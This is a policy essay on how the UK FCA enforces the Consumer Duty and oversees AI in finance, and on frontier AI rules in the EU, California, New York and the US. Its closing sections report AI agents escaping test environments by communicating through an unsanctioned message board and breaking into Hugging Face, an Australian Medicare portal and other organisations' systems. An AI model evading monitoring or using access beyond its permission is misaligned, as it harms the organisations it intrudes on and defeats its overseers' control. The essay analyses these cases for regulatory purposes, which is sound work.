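By July 2026 the FCA had 11 open investigations into possible breaches of the Duty. It opened the first in August 2024, 13 months after the Duty came into force, and had six open when it published the previous edition of *Enforcement Watch*. The July edition lists no completed case, so firms do not yet have a final decision showing what conduct the FCA treats as a breach.

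One investigation concerns a travel insurer that may have "hollowed out" a policy by removing features. Another concerns a small financial advice firm that may not have carried out or documented any fair-value assessments. A breach should be much easier to prove in the second case, since the FCA only has to look for documents the firm should have.

Most of the pressure on firms comes from supervision. The FCA has commissioned around 30 skilled-person reviews that refer to the Duty. When one fund manager, now in liquidation, could not show that it was giving investors fair value, the FCA invited it to stop accepting new money and stop taking fees from its funds.

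This way of working can protect customers years before a fine would, but other firms learn little from it. The public register shows that a firm has agreed to restrictions, but Linklaters complains in *FCA enforcement all eyes on supervision* that the register does not explain why the FCA thought them necessary. Consumer advocates, by contrast, told a House of Lords committee that the FCA was not enforcing the Duty well enough, according to Insurance Post's *Peers told FCA is not up to standard*.

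### Removing rules

The Duty was supposed to let the FCA shorten its rulebook. So far it has removed or updated detailed requirements on mortgage lending and advice that the Duty now covers, and retired two pieces of mortgage guidance. It has also withdrawn 92 old letters to chief executives, according to the FCA's reply to the same Lords committee.

The FCA also increasingly uses the Duty where it might once have written a rule. Oxera's *Consumer Duty board reports* gives the example of the FCA's study of premium finance, which lets customers pay for insurance monthly. The FCA preferred to deal with poor value through supervision, and the estimated saving of £157m a year suggests that supervision can work without a new rule.

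Going further has risks. In Law360's *FCA's Mortgage Rules Revamp Could Boost Misselling Risk*, lawyers said that a proposed rewrite of the mortgage rules around the Duty could lead home buyers into poor decisions and expose them to mis-selling. Removing a detailed rule can also take away customers' right to sue, because they can sue over breaches of many such rules but not over a breach of the Duty. That would make industry-wide compensation, as with PPI, harder to organise.

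### What uncertainty costs firms

In June 2025 the House of Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee published *Growing pains*, a report on the FCA and the PRA, after an inquiry of more than a year. Baroness Noakes, who now chairs the committee, told the Lords in March 2026 that witnesses had often criticised the Consumer Duty for "lacking clarity and proportionality" (Parallel Parliament, *Grand Committee*, 2026). The committee also thought the regulators were too averse to risk.

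An unclear duty might make a firm over-cautious. Suppose a lender expects to make £2m from a new product but sees a one-in-ten chance that the FCA or the ombudsman will later find it unfair, at a net cost of £30m. The expected gain is 0.9 × £2m, or £1.8m, and the expected loss is 0.1 × £30m, or £3m, so the lender will not launch the product, even though it is probably fair and customers might have liked it. If the lender could get a reliable answer on fairness beforehand, it would launch in nine cases out of ten, for an expected profit of £1.8m.

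Some caution of this kind is useful, and banks selling PPI should have shown more of it. But caution is wasteful when it keeps good products off the market along with bad ones, and neither the FCA nor the public can easily count the products that firms never launched.

The cost figures that the committee heard do not measure this, because they cover regulation as a whole. The chief executive of Marsh McLennan, an insurance broking and consulting group, said that regulation in the UK cost the company at least six times as much as in its next most expensive country. The Investment Association, a trade body, said that the industry's compliance, legal and audit staff had almost tripled in number since 2009, which was 14 years before the Duty began. Lord Vaux, a member of the committee, accepted that such evidence might be anecdotal but thought the UK had clearly acquired a reputation for high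 regulatory costs.

Firms may also have held back criticism. The committee noticed that witnesses criticised the regulators more freely in private than in public. Miles Celic, who runs the lobby group TheCityUK, said some firms feared that public criticism would bring "an enforcement punishment beating later". Such fear is worrying for principles-based regulation, which needs firms to tell the regulator early when they do not understand what it requires.

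The FCA replied that it had work under way or finished on most of the committee's recommendations, an answer that Lord Kestenbaum, another member, found "somewhat patronising". The FCA said it had held more than 150 events on the Duty and published examples of good and poor practice. But it would not always give prescriptive guidance, because firms should be free to decide how to meet its requirements. One firm had told MPs that the Duty encouraged it to compete on more than price, for example by using young people's rent payments as evidence that they could afford a mortgage. A detailed rule on acceptable evidence might have prevented this.

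The FCA has a point, and more guidance would not necessarily help. During Treating Customers Fairly, firms combed every FSA speech for hints, and they could do the same with 150 events. Firms would probably learn more from a few fully explained decisions, including decisions that a product was acceptable.

### The ombudsman

A firm could persuade its FCA supervisor that a product is fair and still lose a complaint about it. The Financial Ombudsman Service decides complaints independently, and Principle 12 is so broad that the two bodies could easily disagree about what it requires. The committee asked for reforms to make them interpret the Duty consistently.

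The government and the FCA consulted on changes in summer 2025. The government's proposals would align the ombudsman's "fair and reasonable" test with the FCA's approach and create a formal way for the ombudsman to ask the FCA what a rule means before deciding a case. Customers would generally have to bring a complaint within ten years. The FCA would get more flexibility to handle mass complaints, including by pausing them without first consulting the industry.

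Asking the FCA first seems sensible, as long as it answers quickly and publishes its answers. Aligning the ombudsman's test with the regulator's view is riskier for customers. Under such a test, the ombudsman might have been slower or less willing to warn the FSA about PPI in 2008. The ten-year limit would also matter for products like car loans, where customers may not discover a hidden commission until long after they sign.

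In June 2026 the FCA consulted on narrowing the Duty itself, with lighter requirements for wholesale firms, which mainly serve other businesses but play some part in retail markets. Professional Adviser's *FCA looks to reduce Consumer Duty wholesale and non-UK burden* (2026) reports that most of firms' business with non-UK customers would fall outside the Duty, though advice to people abroad on UK pensions would still be covered. These proposals clarify who has to follow the Duty, which is easier than clarifying what it requires.

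### The growth objective

The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 gave the FCA and the PRA a secondary objective to facilitate the international competitiveness of the UK economy, particularly its financial services, and its growth in the medium to long term. This objective does not override their primary ones. The FCA cannot lawfully ignore fraud on the grounds that prosecuting it would be bad for business, but it can choose the cheaper of two ways to protect customers.

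Ministers have pushed the growth objective hard. In November 2024 the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, said that efforts to eliminate risk after the financial crisis had gone too far, and sent the FCA a "remit letter" on the government's economic policy. The FCA must have regard to that policy and respond every year. In March 2025 the government promised to cut the administrative cost of regulation to business by a quarter, or £5.6bn a year across the economy, by the end of the Parliament. Treasury ministers now review the regulators' performance twice a year and plan to shorten the deadlines for authorising firms. Lord Wilson described these measures on the government's behalf in Parallel Parliament's *Secondary International Competitiveness and Growth Objective (FSR Committee Report) Debate* (2026).

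The committee called for international comparisons of regulatory costs, which the government described as difficult, and in October 2025 it formally challenged the Treasury's reply (A&O Shearman, *House of Lords Committee challenges UK government response to report*, 2025).

Mills argues that protecting consumers and promoting growth can and should reinforce each other. Sometimes they at least do not conflict, since answering a good applicant faster does not harm consumers. The FCA already decides half of new firms' applications within four months. But the official who gave LCF its permission asked several good questions and did not pursue the answers, and a tighter deadline will leave officials less time to do so.

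Some decisions involve a trade-off between growth and consumer protection. After the FCA clarified its rules on checking whether borrowers can afford a mortgage, most lenders changed their approach, and some borrowers could borrow up to £30,000 more. This helps people buy homes and presumably helps growth, but some of them will be unable to repay if interest rates rise or they lose their jobs.

### Does the objective weaken supervision?

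The FCA's plans for supervision resemble the FSA's approach before 2008 in one respect. The FCA told the committee it intended to "less intensively supervise firms that are demonstrably seeking to do the right thing". The FSA made a similar promise to well-run banks and then trusted HBOS too much. The word "demonstrably" helps if the FCA insists on evidence such as customer outcomes rather than settling for a friendly relationship. The FCA also plans to give a named contact to more firms than the 66 that had one in 2025, which should mean closer supervision for some of them.

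Enforcement figures do not show a clear decline. The FCA issued 30 final notices in 2025/26, down from 37 the year before, but secured 17 criminal convictions, up from five, according to the NPA. Many of these cases began before the government's campaign for growth, so they are weak evidence of its effect. Investigations under the Duty have increased.

Replacing detailed rules with the Duty would give the FCA's supervisors more to judge, while supervising trusted firms less and processing applications faster would give them less opportunity to judge it. Each change is reasonable, but making them all at once is probably dangerous. A government that wants fewer rules should expect to pay for more supervision, at least at first.

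The government should also say how much harm it will tolerate. The FCA has repeatedly asked ministers to specify the level of risk they would accept. The committee did not fully agree but wanted the government to be more specific, and Noakes complained that the government's 2025 strategy did not address this. Vaux told the Lords that everyone wanted "lighter-touch regulation", but warned that the shift could go too far and that regulators would get the blame if a serious risk materialised. A regulator in that position has good reason to be cautious, regardless of the instructions in its remit letter.

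An AI regulator could reduce uncertainty for firms more easily than the FCA can. With ten developers to oversee, it could tell each one before a release whether its safety case was good enough, and publish its reasons with the commercial secrets removed. Pressure for growth would be harder to avoid. In the same debate, Wilson told the Lords that five AI growth zones had generated £28.2bn of investment. If the regulator wanted to delay a model from one of those investors, ministers would probably want a say. A duty to publish any instructions they gave would at least let Parliament see who had accepted the risk.

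## How the FCA has handled AI in financial firms

The FCA now uses its Principles for Businesses and Consumer Duty to judge how banks, insurers and lenders use AI, although neither mentions AI. Finance is therefore a direct test of whether general duties can keep up with a fast-moving technology, but only for companies that use AI. The companies that build the most capable models are mostly outside the FCA's perimeter.

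### Why the FCA has no AI rules

The FCA does not plan any extra regulations for AI. It relies on its existing frameworks, which it thinks "mitigate many of the risks", though possibly not all. In December 2025 its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said the main reason was that the technology changes every three to six months. Because the FCA normally has to consult before making rules, a rule about a particular kind of model could be out of date before it took effect. Schuett and colleagues make much the same argument about frontier AI developers.

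This is a good argument against rules that describe the technology, but a weaker one against rules that describe what happens to the customer. British data protection law, for example, has long let people ask for a human to reconsider certain important decisions that a computer made alone. That right makes as much sense for today's models as it did for older credit-scoring software.

The FCA also says its approach is the best way to support growth and competitiveness. That may be true, but it means the lack of AI rules reflects economic policy as well as a judgement about how to protect customers.

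The FCA published an "AI Update" in April 2024 instead of writing AI-specific rules. It explained how existing duties, notably the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime, apply to AI. The Bank of England had done something similar for banks in 2023 with its Model Risk Management Principles. The principles apply to any technology, but the Bank deliberately included factors relevant to AI.

### The Treasury Committee's criticism

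The Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (January 2026) found that about three-quarters of financial firms were using AI. The committee's MPs accused the FCA, the Bank and the Treasury of a risky "wait-and-see" approach. They wanted the FCA to publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much senior managers should know about the systems they answer for. They also complained that the Treasury had not yet used its power to bring important technology suppliers under financial oversight.

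Firms also complained that, although they liked the promise of no AI rules, they struggled to apply the existing ones to new situations, according to *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), an article by the law firm Latham & Watkins published by LawFuel. The lobby group TheCityUK asked for clarity about specific uses, particularly where a firm depends on a long chain of suppliers that the FCA does not regulate. According to its *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, some members wanted non-binding worked examples, while others thought the FCA should clarify its rules only where it had evidence of a problem.

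All three authorities rejected the criticism that their approach to AI was "wait and see" in April 2026, according to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026). They had a fair amount of work to cite. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) lists the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory priority on AI for the year, research on whether AI traders might all sell at once, and the FCA's extensive discussions with firms about their use of AI.

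These replies show that the authorities were studying AI and helping firms experiment with it. But an ordinary insurer could not learn from that work what it had to do, which was the committee's main complaint about the FCA.

### Testing AI with the regulator

The FCA runs two main schemes for firms to experiment with AI, the Supercharged Sandbox and AI Live Testing. The sandbox gives firms computing power, richer datasets and advanced AI tools, so they can try an idea before using it on customers. Live Testing comes later and lets a firm try a system in real conditions with the FCA's support and oversight, according to the trade publication FOW (2026).

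Live Testing resembles the continuing conversation that Black thought principles-based regulation needed. A firm can ask what "fair" means for a particular system while it can still change it, and the FCA can see problems that a written policy would not reveal.

The scheme is tiny, however. The FCA planned two groups of about five to ten firms each, although it said it might accept more. Twenty firms would be about one in every 1,800 that the FCA oversees. The firms also volunteered, so they are probably more careful than average. The FCA promised to publish an evaluation after about 12 months, and other firms would have to learn from that and from the guidance.

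### From broad duties to examples

The FCA published its guidance *AI in financial services* on 19 October 2026. It gives examples of good and poor practice from the FCA's supervision, discussions with industry and testing schemes. It covers three areas: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep working when something breaks).

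The paper's warning about suppliers shows how guidance can make a principle more specific. Principle 3, on management and control, does not mention buying a model from another company. *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers* (O’Hanlon, 2026) reports that the FCA sees a risk of firms relying too much on these providers. After that warning, a bank would struggle to claim it had no reason to consider the problem.

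In late October the Bank of England and the FCA released their fourth survey on AI, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Outside suppliers provided 53 per cent of the AI systems that firms considered most important, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times. Only 24 per cent of firms said they understood these systems in depth, and 81 per cent relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances about safety. About 100 firms completed the whole survey, and they assessed themselves, so the true position could be worse.

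The FSA made the same mistake with HBOS when it accepted the bank's word that its controls worked. If a bank accepts a supplier's word, the FCA may be relying on a bank that is itself relying on the supplier.

Suppose a lender buys a fraud-detection model, the supplier updates it overnight, and the next morning it blocks thousands of legitimate payments. A lender that relied only on the contract would have to wait for the supplier to fix it. A more careful lender would have tested the update on last month's payments first and kept the old version ready. It could have done both without understanding how the model works internally.

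The Consumer Duty raises a different problem, because an AI system can work well on average and badly for the people who most need help. Imagine a bank whose chatbot answers 100,000 customers a month:

| Customers | Number | Share given a wrong answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Vulnerable | 10,000 | 11% | 1,100 |
| Others | 90,000 | 1% | 900 |
| All | 100,000 | 2% | 2,000 |

The bank could truthfully report that the chatbot is right 98 per cent of the time, even though vulnerable customers, a tenth of the total, get more than half of the wrong answers. The duty to avoid foreseeable harm already covers this, and the FCA can make it concrete by issuing guidance for firms to check results for vulnerable customers separately.

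The PRA's fine for Carlos Abarca over his oversight of TSB's main supplier is a useful precedent on accountability, although it did not involve AI. An insurance executive would be in a similar position if they let a purchased model reject claims without asking how often it was wrong or who could switch it off. The existing duty to take reasonable steps would apply to that executive, though guidance could list the questions a reasonable executive would ask.

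Industry reaction was mild. In Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*, Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone said insurers would need different controls for different uses of AI. That is sensible, but it means a short list of examples will leave out many uses.

### AI agents

An AI agent can take a series of actions for its user, such as comparing insurance policies and buying one, rather than just answering questions as an ordinary chatbot does. In the survey, 80 per cent of firms had deployed agents, but only 2 per cent gave them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year.

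The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, sets out expectations for firms that want to offer agentic AI products. One is that they communicate transparently with customers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations*). This extends the Consumer Duty's existing requirements on consumer understanding.

The FCA also sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms, which is more unusual. A technology company whose agent arranges insurance for people may need authorisation, and the Principles would then apply to it. A company that only supplies the model behind a bank's agent generally does not need authorisation, so the FCA can tell it what it expects but cannot fine it for breaching a Principle.

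Agents may also cause harm that is hard to blame on any one firm. 凤凰网 describes a Wharton School simulation in which trading programs that never communicated could still end up manipulating prices by responding repeatedly to one another's trades. The LIBOR traders left emails asking for false submissions, but with these programs there might be no such message and nobody who had planned anything, which would make it hard to show that a firm was at fault. The FCA could still ask whether the firm had monitored its program properly, but a duty on each firm separately is not well suited to a problem caused by the interaction of several firms' programs.

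### Whether the guidance came in time

The FCA met the committee's deadline about ten weeks early, but it did much less well by Rathi's measure. The table lists the FCA's main steps. A summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard also includes the first three.

| Date | Step | Months since the AI Update |
|---|---|---:|
| April 2024 | AI Update on how existing duties apply | 0 |
| October 2024 | AI Lab, which supports firms' experiments | 6 |
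| September 2025 | Confirmation of AI Live Testing | 17 |
| July 2026 | Mills Review of AI in retail finance | 27 |
| October 2026 | Examples of good and poor practice | 30 |
| November 2026 | Expectations for AI agents | 31 |

If the technology changes every three to six months, it changed between five and ten times in the 30 months between the AI Update and the October examples. The FCA could have written rules in the same time. It took about 26 months to bring the Consumer Duty into force after first consulting on it, even though the Duty was a new Principle with detailed rules beneath it.

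*UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that the latest survey put AI adoption at 86 per cent. Most firms that use AI probably started before the FCA published its examples.

The delay had some benefits, because the FCA had more evidence by 2026 and detailed guidance from 2024 would barely have covered agents. Firms' duties applied throughout, so a bank that misled customers through a chatbot in 2025 was already in breach. The guidance came too late for ordinary uses of AI, such as chatbots and fraud detection, but roughly in time for highly autonomous agents, which few firms have yet.

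General duties therefore covered each new AI system as soon as a firm used it, but the FCA was much slower to explain what those duties required. An AI regulator that chose principles because the technology moves fast would also need to publish its interpretations quickly, or developers would face the same uncertainty as the firms that complained to the FCA.

### Rules under another name

The FCA's examples of good and poor practice are not rules, so it can punish a firm for breaching a duty but not simply for departing from an example. In practice the difference may be small. Latham & Watkins advises firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the examples and to be ready to show how they meet the FCA's expectations, and a compliance department that does this will treat the paper much like a checklist.

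According to lawyers in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*, the FCA has found failings in the use of AI at more than 200 firms, and they expect it to respond through supervision and enforcement. That would make the guidance harder to ignore.

The FCA's examples of poor practice work almost like prohibitions, because a firm that recognises itself in one knows it should change. Its examples of good practice are less like rules, because a firm can comply without following them. Copying one does not guarantee compliance either, since a firm may still breach a duty if its customers or systems are different.

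The FSA's open letter on PPI worked in much the same way and survived the banks' legal challenge. The banks worried that a regulator could add requirements without going through the usual rule-making process, and that concern applies here too.

Speed is a fair reason to accept this for AI, as long as the FCA listens to firms that meet a duty in another way. The FCA should also be careful when judging past conduct. A firm has little excuse for ignoring the warning about suppliers in 2027, but the FCA or the ombudsman would have a weaker case if it used the October examples to decide what a reasonable firm knew in 2024.

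Too much guidance would bring back Black's compliance paradox, with firms copying the approved examples and buying the same systems from the same consultants. With AI, that could be dangerous as well as wasteful, because a fault in a popular system would affect every firm using it at once.

### The FCA's own use of AI

The FCA plans to use more AI itself, and in a speech accompanying the October paper it said it was becoming an "agentic regulator", according to LawFuel. It already uses an AI voice bot to direct consumers to the right organisation when they call, and predictive AI to help its contact centre staff. It is also experimenting with language models in authorisations and supervision, where the AI extracts facts and analyses text, and staff make the judgements.

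Software that searches full call transcripts could help the FCA avoid another failure like the one at London Capital and Finance, where it might have detected the repeated allegations of fraud. But a voice bot would repeat the old mistake if it sent callers elsewhere because the product was unregulated. The FCA would also need to test its own suppliers' systems as carefully as it expects firms to test theirs.

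### Suppliers outside the perimeter

A bank can test a supplier's model but usually cannot inspect the supplier's whole business. Parliament partly addressed this in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, which created the critical third parties regime. The Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The FCA, the Bank of England and the PRA then directly oversee the supplier's important services to the financial sector. Their rules, in force since January 2025, include broad duties that resemble the Principles, such as acting with integrity and being open with regulators.

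When the Treasury Committee reported in January 2026, the Treasury had not designated any companies. It told the committee in April that it was gathering evidence, and in July it made its first four designations: the European or British arms of Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that their oversight began on 13 July. That was three years after the Act and 18 months after the regulators' rules took effect.

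On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 to its list of critical third parties. The five companies supply financial firms with services such as investment software, market data and payments technology. Wraight (2026) notes in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that the Treasury expects the total to remain small but faces no legal limit.

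The case for the regime is clear, because three suppliers account for 79 per cent of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported in the survey. Rathi points out in International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services* that when the same companies serve thousands of firms, one failure can spread through the whole system. A single bank can do little about this risk, however well it manages its own contracts.

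But none of the nine is a stand-alone AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, although the committee had asked for major AI providers as well as cloud companies. The regime covers only specific services to the financial sector. Regulators could ask whether Google Cloud would keep a bank's systems running during a power failure, but the designation does not give them authority over how Google DeepMind trains its models.

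The Treasury could designate a frontier AI developer as a critical third party if enough banks came to depend on it. British financial regulators would then oversee the developer directly, under general duties, without a new Act of Parliament. They would still look mainly at disruption to finance, although a model that runs very reliably can be very dangerous in other ways.

### Frontier models

Criminals may use a frontier model to find weaknesses in a bank's software, even if the bank itself uses no AI. In April 2026 the FCA told the committee that it was exploring how to help protect Britain's systems from adversaries who use AI. In May the FCA, the Bank and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier models and cyber resilience. The FCA can use the Principles to require a bank to strengthen its defences, but not to make a developer delay a model that is unusually good at hacking.

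In the Mills Review, Sheldon Mills, who had defended the Consumer Duty as an FCA executive director, examined how AI would change retail finance into the 2030s and beyond. The review appeared in July 2026, after the MPs' criticism (Computer Weekly, *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review*, 2026). The FCA has since said it is building the recommendations into its work.

Mills also suggested that Britain review whether to regulate general-purpose models themselves. Doing so could reduce duplicated work. If 1,000 financial firms each spent £50,000 examining the same model, the total would be £50m. If a regulator instead examined the developer once for £5m, and each firm spent £10,000 testing its own use of the model, the total would be £15m. The regulator could also demand internal test results that the developer would not show to a small lender. Firms would still have to do their own tests,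 because a model that is safe for drafting emails may be unsuitable for mortgage advice.

The FCA later said it was not seeking legislation. This is consistent with Mills, because a review might conclude that no new law was necessary, and general-purpose models raise many issues unrelated to finance. But for now the FCA can hold a small lender responsible for how it uses a frontier model, while it generally has no authority over the model's developer.

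## What frontier AI developers are already required to do

The FCA has little authority over the companies that build frontier models, but other laws apply to them. The FCA regulates firms through general duties, authorisation before a firm can start, supervision while it operates, and sanctions if it breaks a duty. No regime in the European Union, the United States or the United Kingdom applies all four to frontier AI developers. The EU comes closest, with general duties and large fines but no licences. Regulators faced their first serious test in the summer of 2026, when AI agents escaped test environments and broke into other organisations' computers.

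### The European Union's general duties

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, but does not need permission to train the model or release it.

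Article 55 of the Act requires the provider to evaluate the model, partly by trying to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and keep the model adequately secure. These duties are principles in the FCA's sense, because the Act does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable.

Much of the detail comes from a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The ten commitments in its safety and security chapter require a developer to write a safety framework and examine at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each danger, the developer defines levels of risk and decides in advance which levels it would accept.

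Suppose a developer worries that an agent could break out of its test environment. It decides to accept a model that succeeds in fewer than 10 of 100 attempts at a set of difficult exercises. The model succeeds in four, but the developer thinks a more skilful tester might double that, so it assumes eight and goes ahead. The code requires this kind of safety margin, but the developer chose the limit of 10. A supervisor would have to judge whether that limit was reasonable and whether the exercises resembled the systems an escaped agent might attack.

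The developer explains its decision in a report that it normally gives the Commission by the time it releases the model. Under the code, developers should also allocate responsibility for systemic risks among their managers. That resembles the Senior Managers Regime, but no regulator approves the managers and the code creates no personal fines.

Signing the code is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025, and Meta refused. A signatory can rely on the code as evidence of compliance until formal European standards replace it, while a company that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. This is more lenient than the PPI judgment, in which following the FSA's detailed rules did not satisfy its Principles. But the Act gives a full presumption of compliance only to companies that follow the formal standards, so a signatory that followed the code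 and ignored other evidence of danger could still lose, although it would have a better argument than the banks in the PPI case.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a provider that intentionally or negligently broke the law up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. These formal powers compare well with the FCA's.

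### The first inquiries

The Commission soon had a reason to use its new powers. In July several OpenAI agents got past the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, described the incident in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). Separately, a recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

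Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that in October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, disclosed that the Commission's AI Office had sent both companies requests for information. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post that summarises the Euronews report, the AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.

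The Commission's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic were a better start than the FSA made with HBOS, where supervisors took the bank's openness as a reason to trust its managers. They were also quick by the standards of financial regulation, becoming public about ten weeks after the Commission gained its powers. In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies and could open formal investigations before the end of the month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

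### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, so the companies may have a good defence. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a provider puts a model on the market or into service. A developer could argue that legislators meant to exclude agents in test environments.

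The Commission could also argue from the wording that the exclusion does not apply. The exclusion covers only activity before release, so it might not protect a test of a model that customers were already using. It also does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which the Commission could argue includes a test in which an agent breaks into another company's servers. However, the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental escape does not fit that definition well.

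The Commission could also point to Article 55, which requires providers to deal with systemic risks that arise from a model's development as well as its use. Providers can hardly deal with development risks if their duties begin only at release. A developer might answer that Article 55 applies only to models that reach the market, and that an experimental model may never do so.

The dispute is about the Act's perimeter. A research exemption makes sense when an experiment affects nobody outside the laboratory, and a university should not need to file a safety report before trying a new training method. The case for an exemption is much weaker when the experiment breaks into somebody else's computers.

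The FCA had the power to investigate London Capital and Finance, but its staff mistakenly treated the complaints as outside their remit. The European Commission, by contrast, is questioning developers even though it may not have the power to penalise them over their answers. The Commission's approach protects the public better for now. But if a court sides with the developers, Europe's general duties may not apply during the period Bennett considers most dangerous, when companies use their most advanced models internally. Legislators could prevent this by placing the duties on the company, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, and limiting the exemption to research that stays inside the laboratory.

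### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on those that also have annual revenue above $500m. These larger developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they test for and address catastrophic risks, how they use outside assessors and how they manage models that they use only internally.

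California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1bn of damage, in a single incident. Developers must regularly send the state a summary of such risks from their internal use of models. The Californian law explicitly covers internal use, while it is open to argument whether European law does. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report dangers.

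But SB 53 sets no minimum standard for how good the framework must be. A company that promises ten tests and runs eight has broken the law, while one that promises two and runs both has complied. The FCA could ask whether two tests amounted to reasonable care, but California can only ask whether the company kept its promise. The law may therefore discourage developers from promising much.

A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This partly answers ARI's complaint that developers have quietly retreated from their commitments, because customers, journalists and legislators could see the change and react. The state, however, could not reject the change as unsafe.

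California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1m per violation, which a developer with annual revenue of $40bn takes in about every 13 minutes. The EU could fine the same company up to $1.2bn, or 11 days' revenue. A Californian case could involve several violations and embarrass the company, but the penalty alone would be a small deterrent.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, including the revenue threshold and the duty to publish and follow a framework. Penalties can reach $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones.

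The RAISE Act also creates an office to oversee frontier developers inside New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. This is the most direct use of a financial regulator to oversee frontier AI so far. The department already has lawyers, examiners and experience of dealing with large companies, but its staff know much more about finance than about AI. If the office only collects documents, it will not be supervising developers the way a financial regulator supervises firms.

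Both state laws face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Trump and leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI in general). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

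The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards. They could spend January learning how each company works, but could not yet check its controls against a common standard.

The auditors' independence will matter more than the dates. The FCA at least sets the scope of a skilled-person review and must approve the reviewer. An auditor whom a developer selects, instructs and pays, with no regulator involved, would have a strong reason to avoid criticising that developer. The accord would be more useful if auditors had to send serious findings to the government as well as the company, and if the government could object to a poor choice of auditor.

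Secrecy is another weakness of the federal approach, because outsiders cannot tell whether a developer is meeting a standard they have never seen. In early September, before the accord, groups on the left and right asked the administration to release an AI security framework that it had refused to make public, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

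### Reporting an incident

A breach in Australia shows why reporting duties matter. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In October OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft sent representatives to Australia to face a parliamentary inquiry, according to The Queenslander's *AI giants fly in as safety, copyright debates heat up* (2026).

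The table shows how quickly a company would have to make its first report under four regimes if the incident met their definitions.

| Regime | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours |
| FCA's Principle 11 and related rules | Immediately for the most serious matters |

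All of these deadlines are much shorter than three months. But they generally start when the company discovers the incident, so a developer that monitors its agents badly may report late and still comply. Companies also have to report only to the authorities each regime names. None of the AI regimes in the table would require a developer to tell the Australian government that an agent had entered an Australian system.

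The definitions in SB 53 may matter more than the deadlines. A loss of control over a model counts as a "critical safety incident" if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that quietly reads health records might meet neither test. The Hugging Face agents' use of an unsanctioned message board looks more like evasion of monitoring, though lawyers could dispute whether it showed a higher risk of catastrophe.

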